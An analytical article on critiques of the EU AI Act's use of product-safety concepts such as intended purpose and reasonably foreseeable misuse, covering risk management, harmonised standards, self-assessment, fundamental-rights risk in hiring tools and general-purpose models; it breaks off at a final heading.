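# Critiques of applying product-safety concepts such as foreseeable misuse to AI

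## The product-safety model in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (software in a medical device, say), or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use such as hiring, policing or education. For these systems, the European legislature adopted the model it already used to regulate manufacturers of toys, lifts and machinery. Under this model, the maker states what the product is for, anticipates how people will misuse it, reduces the risks and declares that the product conforms to the law. Scholars have disputed since the first draft, in 2021, whether concepts made for goods can work for AI.

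The concept of foreseeable misuse covers cases such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb, which every chair maker knows people do. If safety law covered only use that follows the instructions, a manufacturer could sell a chair that tips over when an adult stands on it and answer complaints by pointing to the leaflet. European practice does not accept that answer. CEN and CENELEC (2021), two European standards bodies, tell product assessors to consider the typical conditions of use, including how users behave. ISO (1999), the international standards organisation, had already asked the writers of safety standards to consider foreseeable misuse alongside intended use over a product's whole life. For machinery, KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German body for workplace safety in standards, describes how the maker starts from the intended use, adds faults and other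 abnormal situations, and then adds the other ways people can be expected to use the machine.

### The New Legislative Framework

The EU's common model for product-safety laws is the New Legislative Framework, which dates from a 2008 Decision and descends from the "New Approach" of 1985. Much of the AI Act's wording comes from the 2008 text, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius showed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The Act's term for the maker is "provider", meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body, such as a hospital or employer, that uses the system under its own authority.

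The legislature first writes essential requirements into the law in general terms. For high-risk AI, these cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They leave open questions such as how accurate a system must be, so the Commission asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail in harmonised standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, which is one reason people argue about who writes them.

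The system then undergoes conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements before it reaches the market. Often the provider does this itself. Where the law requires an outside check, a notified body, usually a private certifier, does it. The provider then affixes the CE mark, and the product can circulate freely in the EU. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate a product and order it off the market, while the provider must keep collecting information about its use and report serious incidents.

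For many products, no outsider examines anything before the first sale. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the reason given in the 2008 Decision, which is that manufacturers have "detailed knowledge" of how they design and make the product, so nobody is in a better position to check it. By contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency must assess and approve a medicine before the company may sell it.

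The contrast has exceptions. Many medical devices need assessment by a notified body, and so can biometric systems, which are among the listed sensitive uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside checks on some systems. Notified bodies will still do the testing for those checks. Firms that sell hiring software continue to assess their own products.

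### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Two definitions matter most in this model, and the 2026 amendments changed neither. In the European Commission's online text of Article 3, point 12 defines a system's intended purpose as what the provider means people to use it for, in which setting and under which conditions. The provider specifies this purpose through its instructions, its advertising and sales statements, and its technical documentation. A provider whose manual says "adults only" but who advertises to children's wards therefore cannot rely on the manual alone.

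Point 13 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as any use that departs from this purpose but that a provider could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how other systems, AI or not, may interact with the product. Providers choose the intended purpose, and defining it narrowly reduces their duties. The concept of foreseeable misuse partly offsets this by extending those duties to some of the uses the provider left out.

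The AI Act applies the concept of foreseeable misuse mainly in Article 9, on risk management. Article 9(2), as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, requires providers to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. They must also estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks that show up in data collected after sale, and adopt measures to manage risk.

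The Act probably requires providers to reduce risks from foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them, though the drafting is unclear. The duty to adopt measures in Article 9(2) covers only risks from the identification step, which mentions only intended use. Read literally, this would let a provider evaluate misuse, record the result and stop. But Article 9(5) calls for the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of Article 9(2), and recital 65 also refers to mitigation in light of misuse. Article 9(5) sets an order of preference that would also suit a physical product such as a chair: safer design first, then controls for risks that design cannot remove, then information and training, until the provider can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably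 reduce through design, development or technical information.

Two more of the Act's requirements mention foreseeable misuse. Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

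Recital 65 narrows the duty to address foreseeable misuse. A provider need not give a high-risk system "specific additional training" to mitigate such misuse, although the legislature encourages providers to consider it. A recital guides interpretation and does not bind by itself, but this one matters because further training is an obvious way to change how an AI system behaves. Providers must still address foreseeable misuse through the rest of the system's design, and through controls and warnings.

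In 2026 the European Parliament and Council were stricter elsewhere in the Act, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers never intended such output, if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". The recital that explains the ban lists "refusal training" among the measures a provider could take. The leniency of recital 65 therefore looks like a policy choice about high-risk systems rather than something the concept of foreseeable misuse requires.

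### A diagnostic aid

Take a program that reads chest scans and marks suspected tumours. The instructions describe it as an aid for radiologists, for use on adults, alongside the doctor's own reading. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, such a program is high-risk if it falls into device class IIa, IIb or III, because a notified body must then examine it. (A hospital that builds the same program for its own use stays outside the high-risk category, since no notified body gets involved. The classification follows the device procedure, and the patient's danger may be identical.)

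Predictably, somebody will run the program on a fourteen-year-old because the patient is there and the program is already open. Busy doctors will also predictably stop examining the scans closely themselves after some months of mostly correct marks from the program.

The fourteen-year-old is the easy case because this patient is outside the stated group but entirely predictable. The rules on data do little for this patient, since under the MDCG guidance training data should represent the intended patient population, which here means adults. The misuse rules offer more protection because they require the provider to evaluate the risk to younger patients and describe it in the instructions. The provider could also build in a check that reads the patient's age from the scan file and stops the program from running if the patient is too young. Under recital 65, it does not have to gather children's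 scans and retrain the program.

Over-reliance is harder to classify as intended use or misuse. A doctor who doesn't read the scan at all is using the program outside its intended purpose, but one who glances at the scan and lets the program's mark decide is arguably still within it. The classification makes little difference to the evaluation under Article 9, since the provider must evaluate the risks of both. Article 14(4) also requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could go beyond a warning by hiding the program's marks until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

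Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 partly misplaces the duty to address automation bias by putting it on the provider. They attribute this to the focus of European product-safety law. Psychological research links over-reliance to the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, but also to workload, fatigue, training and the social environment, which it mostly does not. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversight but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it can be read to include a duty to raise awareness. They still warn that providers may treat their own duty as a matter of adding a notice, and that a single wrong diagnosis will rarely be enough to prove that bias caused it.

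Their argument applies findings from other settings, such as aviation, and assumes that the same causes operate when people oversee AI. That assumption seems fair for a radiology department. If it holds, it weakens the 2008 rationale for this kind of risk, because a manufacturer that knows its design in detail may know very little about working conditions on a night shift. Training can give deployers some of the manufacturer's knowledge. The law firm King & Spalding reads the MDCG guidance as requiring manufacturers to ensure that deployers receive training, partly to reduce foreseeable misuse.

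### What foreseeable misuse leaves out

The program can fail in many ways that are not misuse. A software fault might make it attach marks to the wrong patient's scan, even though the doctor has done nothing unusual. Article 15(4) addresses such malfunctions by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If an outsider tampers with the scans so that the program overlooks tumours, Article 15(5) applies, because it covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, for instance by poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

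The AI Act's concept of foreseeable misuse, borrowed from product safety, excludes abuse that nobody could reasonably have predicted, but its boundary is unclear. Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase that also appears in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. Device makers distinguish this misuse from "abnormal use". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, lists gross negligence, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples of abnormal use. It also describes a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they keep going off, but silencing an irritating alarm is highly predictable behaviour.

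The AI Act's definitions contain no category of abnormal use. Foreseeability is the only test, so deliberate abuse can count as misuse if a provider should have foreseen it. The recital to the 2026 ban likewise covers even foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. The list of such abuses is short for a tumour detector but may be open-ended for general-purpose AI.

### The legislature's case for borrowing

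The first argument is the single market. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the Act's declared objective is to improve the functioning of the internal market and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. As a regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, so a provider faces one set of requirements instead of a possible 27. In recital 66, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the legislature adds that the requirements are necessary and that no less trade-restrictive measures are reasonably available, but it does not compare any alternatives there.

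The second argument, that the procedures are familiar, is a good one for companies already subject to product law. The maker of the diagnostic aid can add AI testing and risk management to the procedures it runs for the device rules, and keep a single set of technical documentation. The argument is weaker for many of the listed sensitive uses, because a company that sells exam-grading software, for example, may have no such procedures to build on. Even for products, the legislature has had to adjust the Act. In 2026 it moved machinery out of the Act's main regime to avoid overlaps, and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

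The third argument is that the duties apply throughout a system's life. Risk management under Article 9 is a continuous process that the provider must regularly review, using findings from monitoring after sale. A substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose, requires a new assessment. For software that changes after release, this is better than a one-off inspection, at least if the monitoring works.

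### The timetable

Nobody has had to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the laws in Annex I. The diagnostic aid falls under the later date. Systems already on the market before their date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

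The delay arose because the standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes the extra time as a chance for the standards committee to publish. A framework that leaves the detail to standards is hard to start without them. The delay is about the only practical experience with the high-risk rules so far, so most criticism concerns the law's design. Critics rely on the text and on what happened with other products, and there is no enforcement record to test their claims against.

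## Harm to fundamental rights as a product risk

The EU's AI Act applies the same risk-management procedure to violations of fundamental rights as to harm to health. Product-safety law has dealt with harm to health for decades, and a tumour detector that misses a tumour does this kind of harm. Hiring software can harm people without injuring them. A woman it wrongly rejects may have lost a job, and if it rejects women more readily than men, she has also lost equal treatment, which the EU protects as a fundamental right. Critics object that a provider cannot estimate violations of rights and then reduce them to an acceptable level, as it would with injuries. They also object that the Act lets the companies that sell the systems and the committees that write technical standards judge what is acceptable.

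### What the Act leaves open

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A chair maker can apply this definition by estimating how often its chairs tip over and how badly people get hurt. But the Act gives no figure for the remaining ("residual") risk that Article 9(5) lets a provider judge acceptable.

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act leaves out three things a provider of hiring software would need to know: what a risk to a fundamental right is and how to assess it, what level of residual risk is acceptable, and what kind of risk management system satisfies Article 9. The third depends on the first two, since nobody can judge whether a system is adequate without knowing what it should measure and what result it should reach. They accept that every legal rule needs interpretation, but are concerned about who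 provides it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, public regulators publish guidance, usually after consulting on a draft. The Commission can also issue guidelines on the AI Act, but Smuha and Yeung expect providers to rely on technical standards instead.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2022) describe the draft Act as a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the "structural differences" between the two bodies of law. They identify three familiar problems in the draft: law that lags behind technology, means that do not match the ends, and institutional path dependence (the tendency of institutions to keep using the tools they already have).

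The Act's history is consistent with the argument about path dependence. Yeung was a member of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019. By their account, the group recommended in 2019 that the Commission consider requiring companies to assess effects on fundamental rights, consult the people affected and accept oversight before use. The Commission's 2020 White Paper instead proposed a conformity assessment like those for toys, radio equipment and fertilisers.

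### A hiring tool with unequal errors

A hypothetical example shows where the two bodies of law differ. Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply for jobs through a hiring tool, which wrongly rejects 30% of the women and 20% of the men. (This assumes everyone agrees who is qualified, which is seldom true in hiring.) The provider can replace the tool with either of two other versions.

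| Version | Qualified women wrongly rejected | Qualified men wrongly rejected | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 200 | 500 | 10 points |
| More accurate | 280 | 100 | 380 | 18 points |
| Equalised | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 points |

If the provider counts each wrongful rejection as one unit of harm, it should choose the more accurate version, which helps both groups but nearly doubles the gap between them. If it cares only about equal treatment, it should choose the equalised version, which helps no woman and harms another 100 men. A defender of the Act could say that the provider should record unequal treatment as a separate harm with its own severity. The provider would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much equality, and the definition of risk doesn't help with that decision.

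The size of the gap also depends on how the provider measures it. In the original version, the difference is ten percentage points. Qualified women are 1.5 times as likely as qualified men to be wrongly rejected, and they get through at 87.5% of the men's rate. This version would fail a standard that capped the difference at five points, but it would pass one that required at least 80% of the men's rate.

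EU equality law has no fixed threshold of either kind. If an apparently neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage, it counts as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. A court asks whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether the means were appropriate and necessary, including whether a less unequal method would have worked. The answer depends on the job and on the alternatives open to that employer, so two employers could use the same tool, with the same ten-point gap, and only one of them might be breaking the law. The provider has to judge the residual risk before the first sale, when it doesn't know the job or the alternatives.

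Under the Act as it stands, the provider first sets the acceptable gap, with help from a harmonised standard if a suitable one exists. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, and a court hearing a discrimination claim against the employer can reach its own view regardless of what the provider wrote in its risk file.

### Can the concept of risk stretch?

Safety engineers often set no fixed limit on risk and instead require it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads Article 9(5) this way. On this reading, a provider must be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it. The test also gets stricter over time, because a bias that nobody can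 remove today stops being acceptable once there is a workable way to remove it. Rights law sets an outer limit, and Teichmann thinks that residual bias which produces "systematic discrimination" would probably be unacceptable.

This reading does constrain the provider. If better training data could halve the ten-point gap at modest cost, the provider would have to use it and could not simply declare ten points acceptable. But the reading only partly fits the text. Article 9(5) calls for reduction "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost, although Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks the provider can reasonably reduce. The outer limit poses a bigger difficulty, because a provider that has halved the gap must still decide whether the remaining five points amount to systematic discrimination, which is close to the question it started with. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act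 has no numeric thresholds for such harms and leaves some of the value judgements to developers, standards bodies and regulators.

Another reply is that courts also balance most rights against other interests. Since 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms" before some kinds of data processing. So it seems wrong to say that rights can never enter a risk assessment. The remaining objection is about who has the power to accept the risk that is left. In a rights case, whoever interferes with the right has to justify the interference to a court, and a benefit to other people does not automatically justify it. The GDPR also gives individuals rights they can enforce themselves, in addition to requiring the risk assessment.

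Defenders can answer that the same is true of the AI Act, because equality law and the GDPR still apply to the hiring tool. Under Recital 63, high-risk classification does not make a system's use lawful under other EU laws. The provider's risk file would then be a first filter, and the rejected applicant would keep her discrimination claim. This is a good answer in law, but it is weaker in practice. Product-safety law relies heavily on people noticing their injuries, as someone who falls off a chair does. An applicant sees only her own rejection and cannot know that the tool rejected 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men.

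Article 27 requires some deployers, who know more about the setting, to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

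Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a city council that bought the hiring tool would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights, but a supermarket chain generally would not. The European Parliament had wanted impact assessments for high-risk systems in general. The council would still depend on the provider for error rates, and Article 27 doesn't limit the gap in error rates it may accept. Deployers may also struggle to assess the impact well. When the Commission's expert group piloted its own checklist, Smuha and Yeung found an "across-the-board lack of understanding" of what such an assessment involves.

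### Standards bodies as rule-makers

If the Act does not set the acceptable level, someone else has to. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that this would be CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write harmonised standards. The draft mentioned neither body, yet Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called them arguably its most important actors. A provider can ignore the standards and interpret the legal requirements itself, but following a standard is cheaper and legally safer. They therefore saw standardisation as "where the real rule-making" would probably happen.

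The same system has produced separate toy standards for trampolines, chemistry sets and games that involve smelling things. Even these standards contain value judgements, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers know more than most people about how trampolines fail, but they have no comparable expertise in deciding how much more often a tool may reject women than men. Smuha and Yeung add that the experts on these committees come mainly from engineering and computer science, and are unlikely to know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified.

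The people most affected have little chance to correct this. Consumer organisations lack the money and staff to follow the committees' work. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected most affected communities to have no experience of standardisation, and some to have no representation at EU level. The European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards. Campaign groups might also have to pay to read the standards, which have traditionally cost a few hundred euros each.

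Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted whether the arrangement was lawful. Since the *Meroni* judgments of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited the power of EU institutions to delegate decisions to outside bodies. Harmonised standards avoid the problem as long as they count as voluntary private documents that courts need not review. If the Court treats them as law, critics can more easily argue that the Commission has handed its rule-making power to private organisations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw the Court moving slowly in that direction, and thought that the AI Act's reliance on value judgements could "plant a constitutional bomb" under the whole framework.

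In 2024, the Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org*, ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission had to give free access to the four standards requested. The judgment weakens the complaint about cost and adds to the doubt about delegation, but it did not decide whether the delegation is lawful. Smuha and Yeung report the scholar Martin Ebers's view that the Court is unlikely to review what a standard requires. At most, Ebers thinks, it would check whether the Commission made an error in publishing the reference that gives a standard its legal effect.

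### Providers as their own assessors

Most providers of stand-alone systems will check their own compliance, whatever the standards end up requiring. Under the 2021 draft, only biometric systems needed assessment by a notified body set up for the AI Act, and even their providers could switch to self-assessment once standards covered those systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that such bodies might never be needed. They thought regulators would also learn less without them, because certifiers explain rules to companies and report back on how the rules work in practice.

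Other products provide some evidence on self-assessment, though it is weaker than critics suggest. Smuha and Yeung cite a 2018 comparison by Larson and Jordan of toy recalls in the EU and the United States. Makers certify many toys themselves in the EU, while the United States requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But the number of recalls also depends on how hard the authorities look and how strict the rules are, so this ratio cannot isolate the effect of self-certification.

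Outside checks have also failed. Smuha and Yeung describe the scandal over the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants after auditing the company's quality management system, but it was not required to inspect the implants themselves. The case suggests that requiring a notified body to certify hiring software would achieve little unless that body tested the software and examined its error rates.

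### What the final Act changed

The legislature left most of this structure in place. Teichmann writes that an outside assessment becomes mandatory where no standards exist, but among the stand-alone uses on the list, Article 43 applies that rule only to biometric systems. Their providers can avoid a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards. Providers of the other listed uses assess their own systems whether or not standards exist.

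Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft because people harmed by a system could not complain to the market surveillance authority, whereas under data protection law they can complain to a regulator and go to court if it fails to act. The legislature responded with Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It also created an advisory forum of stakeholders to advise the Commission. But Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account, and does not create a right to sue an authority that ignores one.

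Article 77 may matter more for the hiring tool. It gives national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to the documentation required by the Act. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached rights law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system. An equality body could find the ten-point gap this way, though a single applicant could not. But it would first have to suspect the tool, and it would need staff who can interpret the results.

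The final Act also gives member states more freedom to set their own rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that the draft would stop national parliaments from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems, with narrow exceptions that need the Commission's approval. Article 2(11) now allows national rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A national parliament could therefore probably limit the gap that employers may accept in a hiring tool, if job applicants count as workers under that article.

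### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for writing the detailed standards, have mostly not finished them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development. The published standard covers how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to help anyone decide whether a ten-point gap is acceptable.

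The process has also drawn official criticism. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reported in 2025 that the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, had opened an inquiry. A civil society organisation had complained that the standards bodies need not publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This supports what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about access, although more transparency would not give affected people a vote.

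If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal, or publish it only in part. Without publication, a standard creates no presumption of compliance. Under Article 41, the Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission must consult the advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

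Common specifications would resolve much of the objection to private rule-making, since a public institution would make the choice and be accountable for it in court. But the Commission would have to be willing to use them, and the EU institutions' decision to postpone the high-risk duties suggests they would rather wait for the standards. For hiring tools, the Commission would also have to state publicly how large a gap between women and men is acceptable, or explain how a provider should decide without a number.

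## Foreseeable misuse without a fixed purpose

Critics argue that the duty to anticipate misuse does not work for general-purpose systems, because their providers would have to anticipate either almost nothing or almost everything. The Act defines misuse as a departure from a system's intended purpose. A hiring tool has a stated purpose, so its provider at least knows which use to test. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT has no single intended purpose. The same system drafts letters, writes code and, if a user pastes in CVs, ranks job applicants.

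Many ordinary products also have many uses, and the maker of a kitchen knife doesn't list everything it may cut. But the knife's hazard is much the same whatever it cuts, so the maker can assess it once. An AI assistant's hazards change with the task. Wrongly rejecting a qualified job applicant has little in common with suggesting the wrong dose of a medicine, and testing for one error reveals little about the other.

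Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as high-risk. Outside regulated products, a provider that intends none of the listed sensitive uses has no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse, however predictable. A provider that intends even one must evaluate the intended use and the foreseeable misuse together, and a system that can attempt most office work could have a very large number of foreseeable misuses.

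### Too little: purposes that providers disclaim

In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, which covered the sale and use of such systems only if they were intended to distort people's behaviour. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it to manipulate people. "Few vendors would admit to such intention", they wrote, and some companies already disguise stalkerware, which secretly monitors another person's phone, as an app for tracking children.

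The legislature partly fixed this in the final Article 5, which bans manipulative techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. A vendor can no longer escape the ban just by denying the objective. The legislature did not similarly change the high-risk category, which still depends on the provider's intention.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, shows why intention is a poor guide. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that it was one of the best language models of its time, had no intended purpose, and came out well before the Commission's draft. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius used the same model to show that the distinction between provider and user (the draft's word for deployer) was disappearing. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a customer could make a translation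 tool or a CV screener by writing a few lines of instructions and adding some sample answers, without training anything.

That customer has decided what the product is for, which is the manufacturer's role under product-safety law. The customer knows almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI knows nothing about the job the applicants want. The 2008 argument for letting manufacturers check their own products rested on the assumption that one company would know both the design and the purpose.

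A later concern is that providers will use their terms of service to stay out of the high-risk category. A provider can forbid recruitment use in a document that few customers read, and still sell to personnel departments. The EU's member states tried to prevent this in the version of the Act they agreed in the Council in December 2022. It let a provider of a general-purpose system avoid the high-risk requirements by excluding all high-risk uses, but only if the provider did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse. The final Act has no such clause.

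### Too much: testing without a stopping point

A manufacturer also relies on a product's purpose to decide when to stop testing. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. The 2021 draft of the AI Act similarly required testing to suit the intended purpose, but testing did not "need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". How accurate a system had to be and how long a company had to keep logs also depended on the purpose. A provider with no particular purpose in mind therefore lacks a definition of misuse, and also doesn't know which tasks the system has to perform accurately or how accurate it has to be.

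Boine and Rolnick think the drafters had a different kind of software in mind. Public debate in the late 2010s focused on statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that used a handful of variables to score the risk that American defendants would reoffend. The danger of a tool like that depends largely on where people use it. Their historical account is plausible, and bias in predicting reoffending is one of the few concrete harms in the Commission's 2020 White Paper. But the drafters would probably have relied on intended purpose anyway, since it came with the product-safety template.

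The Council's 2022 version drew the opposite complaint, that the law would be too demanding. It would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. In a joint statement that year, industry associations opposed this and wanted the duties to stay with companies that put AI to a high-risk use. The associations' members had an obvious interest in that outcome, but independent scholars made a similar argument. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) objected that a developer would have to assess and mitigate risks for every possible use, including ones that no customer had in mind. They expected the cost to favour the largest companies, and proposed attaching the high-risk duties to specific applications, with some minimum duties for all developers.

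"Every possible use" overstates what the Act could require, because its high-risk duties depend on a list of uses. Boine and Rolnick's table of the 2021 version has 21 uses in eight areas, from exam grading to asylum claims. Assessing all 21 would still be a lot of work, because each use needs its own test data, measure of error and standard for acceptable error. That standard is unsettled even for a dedicated hiring tool. A small laboratory that gives its model away probably could not afford these assessments. A developer with billions in revenue could, though it would have to guess the settings in which customers would use the system.

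The objection therefore shows that the burden is heavy and poorly assigned, but not that it is impossible to meet. Assigning the duties to whoever chooses the use would make more sense, but that is the customer, who knows nothing about the model.

### Starting from capabilities

The final Act gives general-purpose models their own chapter, which has applied since August 2025. The European Parliament's research service writes that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. All providers of these models must document them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that arise from those capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took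 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document on how providers can meet these duties, requires its signatories to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers can assess these risks without first deciding a model's intended purpose, for example by testing whether it gives useful help with making a pathogen.

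However, it does so only for these risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but one employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot is far too small a case to count as a systemic risk under the Act. A thousand employers using the same model might count, if it made the same mistakes for all of them. Signatories set their own criteria for how much systemic risk to accept, and the Code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, since following it creates no presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models.

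### When a broad purpose includes a risky one

For everyday misuse, the more relevant reply is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

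Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this if the provider's examples, marketing or general presentation promote that use. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It thinks the presumption "may set a high bar" because many providers expressly advertise their products for recruitment or public-sector decisions.

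This answers the worry about empty disclaimers reasonably well, but it does not catch every foreseeable misuse. If a provider consistently excludes recruitment in both its advertising and its terms, the exclusion appears to hold even when everyone knows that some customers will ignore it. According to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by another law firm, Arthur Cox, a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use cannot be high-risk.

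A court might also reject the Commission's reading. The same draft repeats that foreseeable misuse lies, by definition, outside the intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is. These passages are compatible if foreseeability only settles how to read a provider's vague or contradictory materials. A provider could still object that Article 3 defines the intended purpose by what the provider specified, and that materials that don't mention recruitment don't specify it as a use. The Commission could answer that a company advertising an assistant "for any task" has specified a broad range of uses.

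The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on them closed on 23 June 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), which the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote after the amending law appeared on 24 July, still describes the guidelines as a draft. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the final version should arrive before the high-risk duties apply, and market surveillance authorities will probably use it as a benchmark.

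### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Where relevant to compliance, it must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This partly solves the GPT-3 problem, because the company that chooses the use receives some of the developer's knowledge.

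But the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The exception protects a provider from having to support a business it never wanted to be in. A clear exclusion therefore both keeps the provider's system out of the high-risk category and releases the provider from helping anyone who ignores the exclusion.

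### An assistant that ranks applicants

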